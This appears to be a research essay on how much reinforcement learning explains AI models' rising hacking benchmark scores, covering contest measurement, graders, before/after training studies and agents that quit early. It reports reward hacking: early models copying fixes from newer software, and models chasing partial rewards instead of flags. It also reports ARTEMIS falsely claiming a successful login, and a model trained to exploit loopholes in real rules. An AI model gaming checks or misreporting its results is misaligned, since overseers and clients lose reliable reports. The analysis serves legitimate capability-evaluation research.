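Even a large contest may not measure human skill well. Petrov and Volkov estimated that the agents of early 2025 could solve half of the challenges that took a median participant about an hour. But the contest platform timed people from when they first opened a challenge to when they submitted the answer. This includes any time they spent asleep or on another challenge, which makes people look slower than they are. The times also exclude everyone who never finished. Only strong teams finished the hardest challenges, so those challenges look easier than they would be for a typical participant. AISI estimated the human time for its 32-step simulated network instead of measuring it.

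Models may also have seen the answers to old challenges. According to Shapira, a benchmark called CTFusion showed that success fell from 14.4 per cent on existing challenges to 6.3 per cent in live contests. Harder challenges may explain part of that drop, but the drop is still a good reason to prefer fresh challenges. Leaked answers have affected some published scores on Cybench, a popular set of 40 past challenges. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now solves 92.9 per cent of the set on the first try, so even without cheating, Cybench can no longer distinguish the strongest models well.

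Whether models outperform experts also depends on the task. On the multiple-choice part of AICrypto, a cryptography benchmark, the best model scored 97.8 per cent and the best human expert 94.1 per cent. But on tasks that required carrying out attacks, the experts averaged 81.2 per cent and the best model scored 55.3 per cent.

Contests also favour models because they give a clear sign of success. A team that submits a wrong flag can usually try again, but a client has to spend time investigating a false report. In Lin and colleagues' study, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the server had actually sent it back to the login page. A contest would have rejected the claim automatically, and ARTEMIS could have kept trying.

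### Which ceiling a contest can test

These comparisons can test the skill ceiling if the best specialists take part and have enough time. In the hacking comparisons with strong humans, a person or human team still outperformed the models on the hardest work. This suggests that the models tested hadn't broken the skill ceiling overall, but it isn't evidence of a permanent limit, and the newest models weren't included.

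A score can't test the record ceiling, because it shows whether a model solved a problem but not how. A model could beat every specialist with published techniques, just as the chess models beat their teachers by playing ordinary human moves more consistently. Problems that every human contestant fails are a good place to look for new techniques, but someone still has to study the model's method. The two AtCoder problems that no human solved during the match may have had solutions already familiar to the people who set them.

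A trained model could beat every human contestant even if its base version could solve the same problems given enough attempts. No contest has entered a model's base version alongside it, so comparisons with human scores can't show whether training took the model past its base version's sampling ceiling.

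## How much of the gain in hacking comes from reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is one of several possible causes of the rise in models' hacking scores. Meanwhile, models also grew larger, were trained on better data, thought for longer and used better tools. The best way to separate these causes is to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning. For hacking, researchers have done this mostly with small models.

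### What a program can check

Hacking suits RLVR because many attacks leave evidence that a program can check. To detect crashes, developers can build the target with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program and prints a report when the program misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues used this check on 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. To check a break-in, a grader can hide a random secret where only an administrator can read it.

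A large program can crash in dozens of ways, so training needs a stricter test than whether the program crashes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of open models, describes such a test. The model receives a program's source code, a compiled copy and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers that flaw. It gets the reward only if the crash matches the original sanitizer report in error type and in the function where the error occurred. *CyberGym* instead accepts an input if it crashes the flawed version but not the patched one. Xiaomi rejected this method because it fails when the patch is incomplete or changes something else. The flaws used in training come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, which has collected tens of thousands of confirmed cases.

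A checker that looks only at the result can reward the wrong behaviour. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that a captured flag doesn't show how the agent found it. The CTF-Dojo project raised scores by up to 11.6 percentage points by training agents on 486 runs that had captured flags, but nobody checked how those runs had got the flags. In its programming tasks, Xiaomi caught early models downloading a newer version of the software and copying the fix. Xiaomi then had another agent search for such shortcuts, and closed them until the agent found no more.

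The reward does not depend on originality, and a model usually tries a familiar method first, so RLVR favours an original method only on tasks where familiar ones fail or work less often.

### Why complete exploits are hard to learn from

Bugcrowd says it builds training environments for "some of the leading AI labs", which it doesn't name. Each contains open-source software with a real flaw. Models practise finding a flaw from source code alone, triggering it, using it to take control of the program, fixing it, and judging whether new code introduces one. According to Bugcrowd, the hard part is choosing the right tasks and building graders that models can't cheat. The company doesn't report how much any model improved, so its account is evidence that labs train models to hack, but not that this training explains the models' results.

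Training a model to take control of a program is much harder than training it to trigger a flaw, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. If Opus 4.6 needed 400 attempts to produce its two Firefox exploits, with the same chance of success each time, a group of 16 attempts would contain a success only about 8 per cent of the time. At Mythos Preview's rate of 181 successes in 400, almost every group would contain both successes and failures. Training on complete exploits therefore becomes efficient only once a model can already build them fairly often.

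Xiaomi discards any group of 16 attempts that all succeed or all fail. Its security tasks require only triggering the flaw, which Xiaomi calls a foundation for exploit development.

### Small models before and after training

Three teams have trained models on attack tasks with reinforcement learning and published results from before and after the training. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, trained a Llama model to break weak encryption. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, trained a small DeepSeek model in penetration testing. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a Qwen model to gain administrator privileges from an ordinary Linux account.

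| Experiment | Starting model | Tasks | Before | After | Tries counted per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Easy cryptography challenges | 35% or 10% | 88% | 8 |
| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3, 8 billion | AutoPenBench, 33 penetration-testing tasks | 3.0% | 24.2% | 3 |
| Kong and colleagues | The same | Cybench, 40 contest challenges | 7.5% | 15.0% | 3 |
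| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion, after imitating a stronger model | 12 Linux scenarios | 79.2% | 93.3% | 1 |

None of the three measured pass@k at a large $k$, and none started from a true base model. The Llama and Qwen models had already learned to follow instructions, and the DeepSeek model was already a reasoning model. The results show that reinforcement learning makes small models better at hacking within a few tries, but not whether it takes them past the sampling ceiling.

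Muzsai and colleagues give two starting scores, 10 per cent and 35 per cent. The 35 per cent is probably the fairer comparison, because the 88 per cent is for easy challenges and the 10 per cent matches the untrained model's score across all difficulties. If every challenge were equally hard, a model that solved 35 per cent of them in eight tries would reach 88 per cent in about 40, and one that solved 10 per cent would need about 160. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so the model might need many more tries, but researchers testing how many mathematics problems a model can solve through repeated sampling routinely allow hundreds.

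Part of the gain came from better use of tools. At first, the Llama model often wrote working code but made up an answer instead of waiting for the code to run. The share of its code that ran without errors rose from 39 to 56 per cent, mostly in the first 30 of about 250 training steps. Its success rate rose more slowly, from 10 to 30 per cent over the whole run, so it was probably learning more than how to use the tool. Little of the improvement carried over to a broader set of hacking challenges, where the model in the table gained one percentage point and versions that received hints during training gained about 11 points.

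Kong and colleagues used reinforcement learning in two stages, but only the second resembles RLVR. The first stage rewarded the model for writing the same commands as human experts in more than 500 published walkthroughs, which is a form of imitation. In the second, the model practised on live challenges and earned its largest reward for capturing the flag. Either stage alone raised the number of AutoPenBench tasks solved from one to three, and both together raised it to eight, so practice evidently helped more after the model had learned from the walkthroughs. On Cybench, the model solved only one more task when practice was added to the first stage.

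Normann and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They ran each version of their model ten times on each scenario, and kept the test's passwords, file names and other details out of the training data. The original model succeeded in 49 of 120 runs. It succeeded in 95 after imitating successful runs by a stronger model, and in 112 after RLVR. Imitation therefore accounts for 46 of the 63 extra successes, and reinforcement learning for 17.

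Fifteen of those 17 came from scenarios the model had already solved at least four times in ten. The other two came from Docker group escape, the only scenario the imitation-trained model had never solved. Docker runs programs in isolated containers, and the attacker has to get from a container to the machine running it. The researchers had left this kind of attack out of training. The improvement from zero to two successes in ten runs could easily be luck. A larger Gemma model with no special training escaped in all ten runs, which suggests the Qwen model lacked knowledge rather than practice.

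In this experiment, reinforcement learning mostly made existing skills reliable, as it did in most of the mathematics experiments. It may also fail to get started if the model lacks some existing skill. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports an attempt to train a 7-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities without first showing it examples. The model never used its search tools during training, and its reward barely grew.

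Rewards for partial progress can teach a model the wrong behaviour. Muzsai and colleagues gave up to 0.8 points for correct formatting, valid tool calls and code that ran, and one more point for the right flag. On hard challenges the model learned to collect the smaller rewards and stopped pursuing the flag, so the researchers trained it only on easy ones. Normann and colleagues tried a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. Their model began trying familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work, and its success rate on unfamiliar machines fell from 90 to 75 per cent as training continued.

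Xiaomi provides the only comparable evidence from a very large model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters. The company spent $2.6 million on the model's reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the model's score on Xiaomi's own security test rose steadily during this training. But each training step mixed security tasks with programming, office work and visual design, so it's unclear which kind of practice helped. Xiaomi had also trained the model on many examples of agents at work before reinforcement learning began.

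### Loopholes in social rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside security, attributes more of the gain to reinforcement learning. The researchers simulated 32 real sets of rules as they stood before certain loopholes were closed. One covered air fares, where travellers can save money by booking a cheaper flight that stops at their real destination and getting off there. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans to score as many points as possible, without being told to look for loopholes. Another language model worked out what each plan would achieve. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, so the model had to look for others.

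With reinforcement learning, the model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that people later closed. When prompted repeatedly with its parameters fixed, the same model found 43 per cent, although it produced as many plans and also saw each new rule as the researchers added it. Training therefore helped it find loopholes that it had missed under repeated prompting. The model found 54 per cent when all the plans were sampled at once without feedback, so the advantage of reinforcement learning over sampling alone was smaller, at 7 percentage points.

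Reinforcement learning's advantage disappeared on invented rules in which the researchers had planted loopholes. On one set of 20, it found 52.0 per cent of the loopholes, and a method that combines and varies earlier plans found 52.4 per cent. On another 20, which moved the same loopholes into fictional worlds, reinforcement learning found 52 per cent and sampling everything at once found 61 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that real rules contain many interacting loopholes, so a model benefits from continuing to adapt after it has found the first few. The same may be true of complex software.

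The study isn't evidence that the model learned to hack beyond what human text could teach it, because all the historical loopholes were public and the model may have read about them. Each method also had the same budget, so repeated prompting might have matched reinforcement learning if it had been given many more tries.

### Other explanations for the frontier models' gains

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It was not clearly better at hacking than GPT-4o, the company's previous main model. In the results Kong and colleagues list, GPT-4o solved seven of the 33 AutoPenBench tasks and o1-preview solved five. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved five of 40 challenges and o1-preview solved four. When the testers divided the Cybench challenges into subtasks, o1-preview solved 47 per cent and GPT-4o 29 per cent, but GPT-4o did better on AutoPenBench's subtasks. These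 differences are too small and inconsistent to show whether reinforcement learning helped or hurt.

Results were different for the next generation of models. In tests by Muzsai and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 46 of 50 cryptography challenges within eight tries, and its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 solved 17, when both could run Python code. Without Python, o3 solved 16 and GPT-4.1 solved 13, though a tight limit on length often cut o3's reasoning short. o3 apparently benefited a great deal from being able to try things out and see what happened. But OpenAI doesn't publish how the two models differ in size and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

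Several other causes could have raised the scores of frontier models:

- **Larger base models.** The Gemma model that escaped from Docker every time had 31 billion parameters, while the trained Qwen model that usually failed had 4 billion. Size alone isn't enough, however. An untrained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in only 52 per cent of the runs by Normann and colleagues, far behind the trained small one.
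- **Better data.** In the same experiment, 2,000 examples from a stronger model improved the results far more than reinforcement learning did.
- **Longer thinking.** Kong and colleagues tested models with their chain of thought switched on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved nine AutoPenBench tasks with it and six without, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three with it and five without.
- **More steps and better harnesses.** DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 52.5 per cent of the Linux runs within 20 rounds and in 92.5 per cent within 60. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 also got further with OpenAI's own harness.

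These causes can strengthen one another, so it is hard to assign each a fixed share of the gain. More steps, for example, help only if the model uses them well, and reinforcement learning may teach it to do so.

Anthropic's explanation leaves open how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities, and that they emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. But developers use RLVR to improve these general skills. A model that practises debugging learns to read unfamiliar code, guess what is wrong, run an experiment and revise its guess, and exploit writers work in much the same way.

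The word "explicitly" also leaves open whether the general training included some security tasks. A larger base model or better data could have improved Mythos Preview's coding and reasoning as well. The statement therefore rules out a programme aimed at these particular abilities, but reinforcement learning or any of the other causes could still have made a large contribution.

Coding practice doesn't always make a model better at hacking, either. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares related models given different kinds of further training. Training focused on coding made some much worse at hacking challenges and others clearly better, depending on whether the examples also taught the reasoning the challenges required. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence from Mythos Preview itself.

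### Agents that stop too early

Some models can hack much better than their scores suggest. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro up to 2,000 turns on each ExploitBench flaw. Both models usually quit long before that. More than 90 per cent of their runs ended because the model stopped using its tools, for instance after deciding that further progress was impossible.

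The researchers then told the models to continue whenever they stopped. When the record of a run grew too long, the model wrote a summary and started again from it. The average number of capabilities per run, out of 16, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo. Progress slowed as the runs went on. DeepSeek gained about 1.6 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

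One reason may be that the models recorded what they had failed to do as impossible. Many summaries described some capability this way, and runs with such a summary were about half as likely to go on to achieve it. Flaws that are hard to exploit probably lead to both the pessimistic summaries and the failures, but some models later achieved what they had declared impossible. Kang and colleagues therefore restarted a model from a summary once four of its last 20 responses were attempts to stop, and told it to write that it had "not yet found a way" instead of calling something impossible.

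They tested these changes on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. MiMo reached 32 per cent of the possible capabilities across three runs when it chose its own stopping point, 53 per cent with simple continuation, and 67 per cent with the two changes. It also ran its own code on five of the flaws, up from none.

MiMo's score doubled without any further training. If Xiaomi had trained MiMo to keep going, a standard benchmark might have shown the same improvement, and readers could easily have mistaken it for new knowledge of exploits. Some of what reinforcement learning adds to a frontier model may be this kind of persistence. It probably doesn't explain Mythos Preview's whole lead, because Mythos Preview reached 91 per cent on the same 21 flaws within 300 turns. However, the comparison favours Mythos Preview, since the flaws chosen were ones it had already exploited.

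The study can't show how much of MiMo's ability predates reinforcement learning, because both models had already had that training. It also doesn't show that MiMo has overtaken GPT-5.5, which reached 59 per cent on these flaws but had only 300 turns.

### The missing experiment

A developer could answer much of the question by testing a frontier base model and its trained version on the same flaws, with the same harness and many attempts. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

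The base model might fail only because it had never learned to use the tools, so the developer could first train it to imitate a few hundred ordinary programming sessions that contain no security work. The flaws should be newer than both versions' training data, and the harness should restart either version if it stops early. A grader like ExploitBench's would measure how far the base model gets even when it never completes an exploit.

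If the base model exploited the same flaws at least once in 256 attempts, reinforcement learning would mainly have made an existing ability reliable. If the base model failed all 256 attempts on a flaw that the trained version usually exploits, its success rate on that flaw would probably be below 1.2 per cent. That would show that training had made a very large difference, though not that the base model could never find the exploit.

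Making 256 attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws would cost about $2.1 million for each version at Mythos Preview's average of $204 per run. MiMo's runs in the early-stopping study cost about $15 each, so Xiaomi could run the same test for roughly $150,000 per version, or 6 per cent of what it spent on the model's reinforcement learning.

A third version, trained by reinforcement learning on everything except security, would test Anthropic's explanation. If it hacked as well as the full model, the ability would have come from general training. Repeating the comparison with the previous generation's base model would show how much of the gain came from a better starting point.
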